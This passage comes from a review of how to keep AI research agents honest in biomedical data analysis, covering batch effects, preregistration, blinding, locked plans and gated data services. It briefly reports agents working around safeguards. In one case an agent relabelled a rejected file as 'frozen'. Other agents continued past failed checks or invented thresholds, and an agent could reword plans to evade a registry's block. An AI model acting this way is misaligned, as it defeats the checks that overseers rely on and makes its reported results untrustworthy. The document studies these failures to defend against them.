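A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and almost any change to the file changes the code. A hash can show that a plan is unchanged but not that the plan came before the data, as *ContextEcho* (2026) notes. Proving the date requires an independent record, such as a public registry. *Layered Mutability* (2026) acknowledges that readers must take its authors' word for the date of its plan, which was stored in a private repository.

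The researchers on that project also found that their code didn't match their plan. The registered rule required two families of language models to pass, but the script that applied it required only one. They corrected the script 42 seconds after it had printed the result. *SlowLab* (2026) locked 167 files and blocked its experiment from starting if any had changed, but the preregistration documents weren't among them. A lock should therefore cover both the plan and the code that applies it.

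Even a reliable time stamp doesn't prove that the agent hadn't already looked at the data. A safer arrangement keeps the measurements on a separate service that releases them only after receiving the locked plan. In the example, the service would first provide the sample list, then the artificial protein, then protein P from the first three hospitals, and finally the data from hospital D. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) describes a related precaution, in which a one-time marker preceded every access to real outcome data and a log recorded it.

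### Blind analysis

A locked plan can't anticipate every peculiarity of the data. Blind analysis lets the analyst respond to unexpected ones without knowing which choice favors the hypothesis. A program hides the true result by adding noise, shifting the values or scrambling labels. The analyst makes every decision and debugs the code on the altered data, then lifts the blind and runs the final version. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) urged other sciences to adopt the method, which was already considered essential in parts of particle physics and cosmology. Researchers can do further analysis after lifting the blind, but MacCoun told Stanford News (2015) that they have to report it as "post-blind" and less credible.

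The choice of which variables to scramble affects how much the analyst can see of a batch effect. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* recommends shuffling the outcome and leaving the predictors unchanged. In the protein study, the program would randomly reassign the readings among the 200 people but keep each person's diagnosis and processing season. The analyst could still see that most patients' samples were processed in spring, but not that the spring readings were higher.

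Shuffling the readings only within each season (restricted permutation) would keep both facts visible. It would hide less of the disease effect, because 36% of any real difference (r², with r = 0.6) would remain in an unadjusted comparison. Under complete confounding, this shuffle would hide none of the effect, so the estimability test should come first. Blinding doesn't remove confounding, so the final code still has to adjust for season.

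Analysts can use blinded data to fix problems in a registered plan. In *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, a psychology study, the analyst found and corrected an inconsistency in the plan while working on blinded data. The analyst received the real data only after registering the final analysis, so they couldn't have chosen the correction to produce a desired result.

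AI agents have also worked under blinding. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) let agents carry out particle physics analyses almost alone and concentrated human oversight on the decision to unblind.

Blinding an agent requires making the files it shouldn't see inaccessible, because telling it not to look isn't enough. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes an attempt to blind an AI reviewer by leaving all the figures out of its instructions, but the same instructions listed two files that contained the figures.

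### How closely people follow their plans

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, collected 38 plans behind articles that had earned a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science*. They excluded 11 because the final plan was hard to identify or lacked basic details. Of the other 27 studies, two followed their plans completely, and in one the researchers disclosed every deviation. In the remaining 24, the researchers failed to fully disclose at least one deviation, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding data (12).

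Not all deviations from a plan are serious, and some improve a study, but readers can't tell which kind occurred without checking the plan. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, only 28% of the manuscripts checked had either followed their plans or disclosed every change.

Evidence is mixed on whether registration changes results. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 registered psychology studies with 193 related unregistered ones and didn't find that the registered studies had a lower share of positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors. In the early registry that *Study preregistration* examined, 16% of registered hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with 46.6% of unregistered ones. Researchers decided for themselves whether to register, so neither comparison isolates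 the effect of registration.

Software can enforce an analysis plan on an agent more strictly than a journal does on a psychologist. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the command that ran the experiment would not start if the protocol differed by a single byte from the committed version. Deviations went into an append-only log. Stopping rules also need this kind of enforcement, because agents often continue past a failed check.

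Checking a report against its plan is harder to automate. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) assigns part of this job to a validation agent, which compares the planned analysis with the registration. But automated review can miss obvious errors. In one project Chen's team describes, a server fault caused a substitute agent to take over. It counted every significant result as support for a hypothesis, even when the effect went the wrong way, so nearly every analysis seemed to support the hypothesis. The automated review missed the error, but a human reviewer caught it. After the correction, only 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis.

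### Registering for the next model

Researchers also use language models as measuring instruments, for example to classify thousands of documents. The documents and the model already exist, so a researcher can reword the prompt until the classifications support the hypothesis and only then register it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a model that doesn't exist yet:

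1. Finalize the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Register them, along with a precise rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to be released.
4. Run the registered procedure on that model and report the result.

The researchers tested this on two tasks with no true effect. In the first, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the correct share was taken to be zero, and a manipulation counted as successful if the model labeled at least 3% as AI-written. In the second, models judged which day had fewer calories in 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. The second day was lower about half the time, and the threshold for success was 53%. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models.

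| Task | Manipulations that worked on one model | Of these, failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |

The team also followed its own protocol. It registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. One of seven manipulations that had worked on the previous model still worked on Grok 4.20. Even when a researcher chose the most promising manipulation to register, at least 60% of those choices failed on the next model. Testing on a new model detected real effects about as often as repeating the test on the same model. The median wait for a new release was about ten days.

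About a quarter of the successful manipulations still worked on the next model, apparently in part by chance. In the diary task, 27% of them carried over, but 24% of all valid results crossed the threshold, so success on one model gave almost no information about the next. The protocol removed most of the advantage of searching, but it couldn't reduce false positives below the rate for an unselected prompt, which was high because 53 out of 100 is easy to reach by chance. In the peer review task, 26% of the earlier successes crossed the threshold, compared with 12% of all valid results, so some manipulations probably did transfer.

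This protocol offers no protection against batch effects, because the new model would analyze the same confounded samples.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, considers experiments in which AI agents are the subjects rather than the analysts. One example tests anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to drift toward a number mentioned earlier. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across 2,430 versions of the experiment, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion.

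In Vaccaro's template, researchers report the exact model version, the full prompts, and how many prompts and models they tried in pilot work. They can also plan in stages, as long as they fix the rules for moving between stages in advance. Disclosing pilot work would be just as useful when an AI agent does the analysis.

### When an agent writes the plan

Preregistration assumes that whoever writes the plan doesn't know the result. An agent that remembers a public data set's findings from training could register a "prediction" that it already knows the data support. Removing names helps but is difficult to do thoroughly, so new, unpublished data are the safest test. For their reproducibility tests, Alizadeh and colleagues had three assistants remove titles, authors and research questions from the materials, but a later scan by Claude Code still found authors' names in file paths and links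 to personal repositories.

An agent can also draft 20 plans in minutes, try them all on the data and register the one that works. Economists have argued that registration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes registration more necessary, because a hidden search becomes easy. But registering after such a search gives no protection unless researchers disclose the search.

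A user could instead register all 20 plans privately and later reveal only the successful one. Thomas and colleagues point out that one registry, AsPredicted, blocks near-duplicates and that another, OSF, makes registrations public after an embargo. An agent could probably get around AsPredicted's block by rewording its plans.

Bisht and colleagues propose a central public register for AI-generated hypotheses. An agent would have to file each hypothesis in machine-readable form before starting any simulation or automated laboratory test. Registration is extra work for people, but an agent's software could do it with one automatic request. If 19 hypotheses failed and one succeeded, readers could then see all 20.

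The failures could also help train later systems. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed syntheses outperformed experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. They haven't tested the register, and they acknowledge that getting everyone to use it would be hard. The register would also have to record more than hypotheses to help with batch effects, because "protein P is higher in patients" would be worded the same whether the design is balanced or completely confounded.

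CONFIRM corrects for undeclared searching by using the full log of an agent's session, a record that human analysts seldom leave. It counts the tests in the plan, the agent's history and the analysis, and corrects for the largest count. If the plan declares one test but the history contains 20, the p-value has to be below 0.0025 instead of 0.05. If the search history is unknown, CONFIRM withholds the claim.

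A complete log of one session doesn't rule out an earlier one. A user can explore the data with one agent, delete the session, and give the plan that worked best to a new agent, whose log will show no sign of the exploration. If the data exist only on a controlled service, its access log would show the earlier visit, but no log can show that nobody has already looked at a data set that anyone can download.

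## Building the checks into an automated research workflow

A locked plan is limited to the comparisons that the data allow, but an agent that joins a project before the laboratory has measured anything can still change which comparisons will be possible.

### Designing the experiment

Suppose a laboratory has blood from 12 patients and 12 controls, and two plates with room for 12 samples each. The simplest precaution is random assignment, in which the agent shuffles the 24 samples and fills the plates in that order. This keeps anyone's habits from putting most of the patients on one plate, but it can still happen by chance. A split at least as uneven as nine patients and three controls on one plate comes up about 4% of the time.

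Blocking, which means spreading each group over every batch, rules this out. The agent puts six patients and six controls on each plate, so the imbalance p₁ − p₀ between the plates is zero. It randomizes only which six of each go on which plate and which well each sample goes into. Randomizing the wells and the running order also protects against influences the agent doesn't know about, such as a warm corner of the incubator or a drifting instrument, because these have no systematic link to the diagnosis.

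Sometimes blocking is impossible, for instance when a laboratory has to measure patients this year and controls next year. The laboratory can then run the same reference sample in every batch and divide each reading by the reference's reading. The Quartet Project, which makes reference materials from the cells of a father, a mother and their identical twin daughters, has tested how well this works. Yu and colleagues used one twin's cells as the reference and the other three people's as study samples. Each of 15 batches supplied one sample from every person in a balanced version of the data, while each batch in a confounded version supplied study samples from only one person.

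The researchers then grouped the samples by similarity and scored how well the groups matched the three people, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. ComBat and subtracting each batch's average both scored 1 on the balanced data and about 0 on the confounded data. The ratio method did well on both. It also worked with poor references. After the researchers added noise three times as large as the normal variation, its signal-to-noise score on the confounded RNA data was still 10.3, compared with less than zero for uncorrected data. Including three reference samples on a plate of 96 raises the cost by 3.2%.

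Surrogate variable analysis also did well on the confounded data, but this doesn't contradict the earlier argument that no method can correct for complete confounding. Each person's samples came from several batches, so the batch shifts partly averaged out, and the method uses the group labels to decide which differences to preserve. Neither the averaging nor the labels would help if all the patients were in one batch and all the controls in another.

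The test also favored the ratio method, because the reference and the study samples were the same type of cultured cell from the same family. A batch might affect a patient's tumor differently than it affects the reference cells. Yu and colleagues mention an earlier simulation in which the ratio method, like the others, performed worse under strong confounding. Genes that are inactive in the reference also cause a problem, because they put a zero in the denominator. *Multi-omics data integration using ratio-based quantitative profiling with Quartet reference materials* suggests adding a small constant, which makes the division possible but can't supply the missing information about the batch.

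Blocking and reference samples can fix problems that later analysis can't, because they change the data being collected. If each plate holds both patients and controls, a plate effect raises the measurements of everyone on one plate, while a disease effect raises those of the patients on both. But these methods only protect against differences that arise after the laboratory introduces them. If two hospitals stored blood differently, blocking the plates doesn't remove that difference, and a reference sample added at the laboratory can't reveal it because neither hospital stored that sample.

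### Four hospitals, one without controls

Most agents receive data that somebody else has collected. In this invented example, a central laboratory has measured 500 proteins in blood from 300 patients at four hospitals. Half the patients have a certain lung disease (the cases) and half don't (the controls). A user asks the agent which proteins differ between cases and controls, and which differ between severe and mild disease. The measurements are on a separate data service, which at first releases only the list of samples.

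The agent first audits this list, which has 306 rows because six people appear twice. It removes the duplicates and confirms that blank cells mean missing values. *OpenScientist* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) reports that its research agent at first read blanks as zeros, so it counted people without a brain scan as having a negative scan. It also treated duplicate records as separate people.

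The list has no batch column. The service therefore reads the headers of the raw files, which show that the laboratory used two instrument runs. Within every hospital, the cases and controls are evenly divided between the runs, so adjusting for run will cost almost nothing. The hospitals themselves are a bigger problem:

| Hospital | Cases (a) | Controls (c) | Contribution to the comparison, ac/(a + c) |
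|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 18.75 |
| C | 20 | 60 | 15 |
| D | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 53.75 |

The last column uses the formula for effective sample size from Nygaard and colleagues. Hospital D adds nothing because it has no controls to compare with its 60 cases. A regression that includes hospital would still run on all 300 people and report a sample size of 300.

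Leaving hospital out would be worse. If hospital D's readings for some protein are one standard deviation too high, the false difference between cases and controls is 0.4 standard deviations, with a p-value of about 0.001. A model that used only the hospital to predict case status would have an AUC of 0.77.

The audit also finds that all 60 severe cases come from hospital D and all the mild ones from the other three. Severity and hospital are completely confounded, so the workflow stops here for the user's second question. The service keeps hospital D's measurements locked, and the agent reports that the effect of severity cannot be estimated. It can also suggest adding 30 mild cases from hospital D, which would contribute 60 × 30/90 = 20, as much as hospital A contributes to the other comparison. The laboratory would have to measure them alongside stored samples from the severe cases, since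 otherwise the new run would be another confounded batch.

The comparison of cases and controls can go ahead with the 240 people from hospitals A, B and C, although it now applies only to mild disease. Before the service releases any measurements, the agent locks an analysis plan whose model includes hospital, run, age and sex. The agent uses hospitals A and B for exploration. Hospital C is the held-out site, where the agent may test one protein, once.

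In the exploratory data, a Bonferroni correction for 500 proteins requires a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. Two proteins pass. Protein H differs by 0.72 on average, but by 1.4 at hospital A and not at all at hospital B. Protein Q differs by about 0.70 at both hospitals.

The plan's negative control is free hemoglobin, which this disease shouldn't affect. At hospital A it is higher in the cases, whose blood had waited longer on the ward. The plan requires the agent to drop any protein whose difference changes by more than a fifth after adjustment for hemoglobin. Protein H, which also leaks from burst blood cells, shows no difference after the adjustment. Protein Q's difference falls only to 0.68. The service then repeats the whole search 99 times, each time shuffling the diagnoses within each hospital and run. The largest difference in a shuffled table is typically about 0.5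 and never reaches 0.70, so luck in searching 500 proteins is unlikely to explain protein Q's difference.

The agent submits protein Q, and the service runs the frozen code on hospital C. The difference there is 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.06, which is a weak pass. With only 20 cases, the test would have missed a true difference of 0.5 about half the time, and after a failure the agent could not have tried another protein.

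The agent can report that protein Q is probably higher in mild cases than in controls, that it was found by searching 500 proteins, and that one planned test at a third hospital supported the finding. It should give the sample size as 240 and state that the data can't link the protein to severity. A difference of 0.55 standard deviations corresponds to an AUC of about 0.65, which is too low for a diagnostic test. It is also well below the 0.77 a model can reach by recognizing the hospital, so a user who compares only the two AUCs would choose the model that relies on the site confound.

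### Which check catches which failure

No single check would have been enough in this example. The table shows how some common failures fare against each one.

| Failure | Audit of groups and batches | Negative control | Shuffling within batches | Locked plan | Held-out hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital supplied only cases | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No | Usually |
| The model leaves out a recorded batch | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No | Sometimes |
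| A long search produces a chance result | No | No | Yes, if it repeats the search | Yes | Yes |
| Test data leak into training | No | No | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| The agent recalls a known marker and ignores the data | No | No | Yes, if the agent analyzes the shuffled table | No | No |
| Cases' blood waits longer at every hospital | No | Yes, if waiting affects the control | No | No | No |
| A drug that only cases take raises the protein | Only if someone recorded the drug | No | No | No | No |
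| An unrecorded batch is shared by every hospital and doesn't affect the control | No | No | No | No | No |

The last row could easily occur in the example. Suppose the central laboratory changed a reagent partway through without recording it. By chance or habit, it had measured 70% of the cases but only 30% of the controls from every hospital before the change. If the old reagent gave readings one standard deviation higher for protein Q, the false difference would be 0.4 standard deviations at hospitals A, B and C. The test at hospital C could then appear to confirm that difference. Shuffling the labels within hospitals would break the link between diagnosis and reagent, so the real labels would still look better than the shuffled ones. Hemoglobin would show no difference if the reagent didn't affect it.

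Surrogate variable analysis might detect the change of reagent but couldn't distinguish it from an unknown subtype of the disease. A randomized layout would have prevented the problem. Once the data have been collected, the best remedy is for another laboratory to remeasure the samples in a new random order.

### Rules in a prompt and rules in a data service

A developer could write all these rules into the agent's instructions. In DMAIC-Bench, a rule of this kind helped one model but made another much less likely to continue when continuing was correct. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), by the IdeaHorizon team, compares three ways to enforce a rule, based on experience with the team's own research platform. Putting the rule in the prompt was the weakest, because a model under pressure to finish would restate the rule and then work around it. A check after the run came too late to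 undo anything. Software that made the forbidden step impossible was the strongest, for example by blocking an experiment until its plan was frozen.

In one workaround the team describes, the platform's tool for freezing documents rejected a file, so the model saved the file again and labeled it as frozen. The platform now rejects any file labeled as frozen that hasn't gone through the tool. These accounts come from the system's own developer and aren't backed by a benchmark, so they show that such workarounds happen but not how often.

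DMAIC-Bench had its own data service, called a data steward. In nine of its stop tasks, the steward withheld the next data set unless the agent declared that the relevant check had passed. No agent got unauthorized access to withheld data in any reported run. But the steward didn't compare the agent's declaration with the right answer, so a wrong declaration could still release the next data set. Estimability is easier to enforce, because the service can calculate it from the sample list without relying on the agent.

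Peng and colleagues also point out that a file can't be locked if the valid analysis and the forbidden one both need it. In the four-hospital example, locking hospital D's file prevents the comparison of severe and mild disease, but an agent that has the files for hospitals A and B can still omit hospital as a covariate in its regression. The service would need a second control that admits a result to the final report only if the registered model produced it.

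Several recent systems already protect held-out data in this way, though for general research tasks and not for batch effects:

- In *Scientist World* (2026), the agent's method becomes read-only before the hidden test starts, and the test program comes from a clean copy that the agent has never been able to edit.
- *ScienceClaw* (2026) keeps the hidden labels inside the scoring program. In one task it counts the agent's queries from signed receipts, and missing receipts count as a failure.
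- *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) keeps held-out scores out of the agent's memory, so they can't guide later revisions.

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes an even safer arrangement, in which the researchers assembled the held-out data only after the agent had finished its search. The paper warns that an agent with internet access could otherwise download the data. The same risk applies to public collections such as The Cancer Genome Atlas, where locking a local copy achieves little unless the agent is also offline.

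### What published research agents check

Of the biomedical agents considered here, *GenoMAS* (Liu, Li and Wang, 2025) has the most explicit step for batch effects. Its six agents work as a team to look for genes linked to a trait, following written guidelines for each stage. Liu, Li and Wang scored the team's gene lists against experts' lists using F1, which penalizes both wrong genes and missed ones.

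| Input | GenoMAS | Biomni |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 60.5% | 14.8% |
| Data prepared by experts | 95.3% | 89.2% |
| Data prepared by experts, no batch correction | 69.6% | not reported |

Batch correction made a difference of 26 percentage points. Part of that difference probably reflects agreement with the experts' own pipeline, because the benchmark treats batch correction as a standard step. The main text doesn't describe a check, before correction runs, for confounding between batch and trait. On an unbalanced data set, automatic correction could therefore erase a real difference or create a false one.

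GenoMAS's performance fell from 95.3% to 60.5% on raw data. Its preparation of the gene measurements closely matched the experts' version (91%), but its preparation of the patients' clinical information did not (33%). Errors in the clinical information can change who counts as a case, so even a perfect estimability test could be run on incorrect data. These results came from 2025 models, and current ones would probably do better.

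Roberts and colleagues ran a negative control on OpenScientist by giving it two versions of a data set on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, one with the real disease stages and one with the stages shuffled. The agent found 6,653 differences in gene activity between stages in the real version and 582 in the shuffled one, where a valid analysis would usually find few or none. It identified the signal in the shuffled data as unusually weak, but then proposed to "re-analyze Dataset R with alternative normalization to recover biological signal", although shuffling had left no signal to recover. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that some hypotheses still had statistical support in randomized data, and that the system doesn't correct for the number of tests across its rounds of analysis.

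*OpenScientist* doesn't describe shuffling within batches, so its control couldn't show whether the agent mistakes batch effects for disease effects. This matters for the paper's own example, because 58% of all genes differed between stages in the data that produced the original hypotheses. Cancer may really change that many genes, but Akey's team treated a similar share as a warning, and the main text of *OpenScientist* mentions no check on how the laboratory processed the samples.

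*Biomni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that writes its own plan for each request and revises it as results come in, without fixed templates. The paper describes no required check for batch effects in this process, and one of its case studies suggests why such a check would be useful. Biomni analyzed temperature readings from wearable sensors and reported that people warmed by an average of 2.19°C after meals, with individual changes of up to 15.56°C. It attributed the spread to differences in metabolism. No meal warms a person by 15°C, so a sensor that had been cold or off the skin is a far better explanation. Biomni's developers stress that a scientist has to verify its output, according to epocrates' *Stanford open-source AI agent runs biomedical lab research* (2026).

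Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that their AI system works best with clearly labeled and properly normalized data, and that some early runs reached different results depending on how people had prepared the input. In one run, the system verified that the groups of mice were balanced, but the main text mentions no check of the batches in which the laboratory had measured them.

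Scientists judged 85.5% of Kosmos's statements about data analyses to be accurate. They could mark a statement as supported if their own analysis reproduced it, so a statement based on a batch effect would pass if the evaluator used the same confounded table. Testing a finding on another group's data is a better safeguard. The researchers did this for a finding about aging neurons, which held up with a smaller effect. Kosmos can't fetch public data for such a test by itself. The Kosmos paper describes another system, Robin, too briefly to show whether it checks for batch effects.

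*Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* notes that Medea, a newer omics agent, includes steps for verifying its work and for declining to answer.

### Costs and false alarms

An OpenScientist run typically costs less than $10, so running the 72 null data sets needed to show that an agent's rate of false findings is below 5% would cost less than $720. Holding out data is a bigger drawback because it leaves less information for the exploratory stage. In the four-hospital example, reserving hospital C removed 28% of that information (15 of 53.75).

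False alarms also waste people's time. If a sound study has to pass six independent checks and each wrongly fails 5% of the time, 26% of sound studies will fail at least one. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) used a deliberately oversensitive program to search agents' files for signs of leaked test answers. The program raised 348 alarms across seven tasks, and a person who read them all found no real leak. Many came from agents that had used the phrase "ground truth" for test cases they had invented. A workflow should therefore have few checks, each with a limit based on how much bias would matter, and a person should be able to overrule a failed check and record the decision.

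Missing metadata are harder to handle. A service that required a batch label for every sample would exclude many published data sets and might encourage agents to make labels up. On IdeaHorizon's platform, one check required a numerical threshold for refuting any hypothesis. For a historical question with nothing to measure, the model invented a threshold based on gaps of 20 and 30 years. The service should therefore take batch labels from raw files or the laboratory and accept "unknown" as a label. An agent could still explore data with unknown batches, but it could not present the result as confirmed.

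The same distinction answers much of the objection that fixed checks block legitimate exploration. *Research-Native by Construction* provides evidence for the objection. An earlier version of the platform ended a run whenever an automatic check failed. Agents later corrected 11 of the 87 recorded failures, and the rest never passed. One check required at least five citations, which a short paper with three good ones could not meet. The team kept the checks but sent their results to a reviewer. Exploratory runs can now proceed without a hypothesis, but they don't count as confirmation, because the material that suggested an idea can't also test it.

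For batch effects, this means applying the strict rules to held-out data and to the claims in the final report, and leaving most analyses unrestricted. Some exploration will still be lost. Hospital D's 60 severe cases might contain two subtypes of the disease, and the lock that prevents comparison with the other hospitals would also prevent an agent from finding them. The service could release hospital D's file to a separate session without access to hospitals A, B and C, where an agent could look for subtypes among the severe cases but couldn't compare them with patients from the other hospitals.
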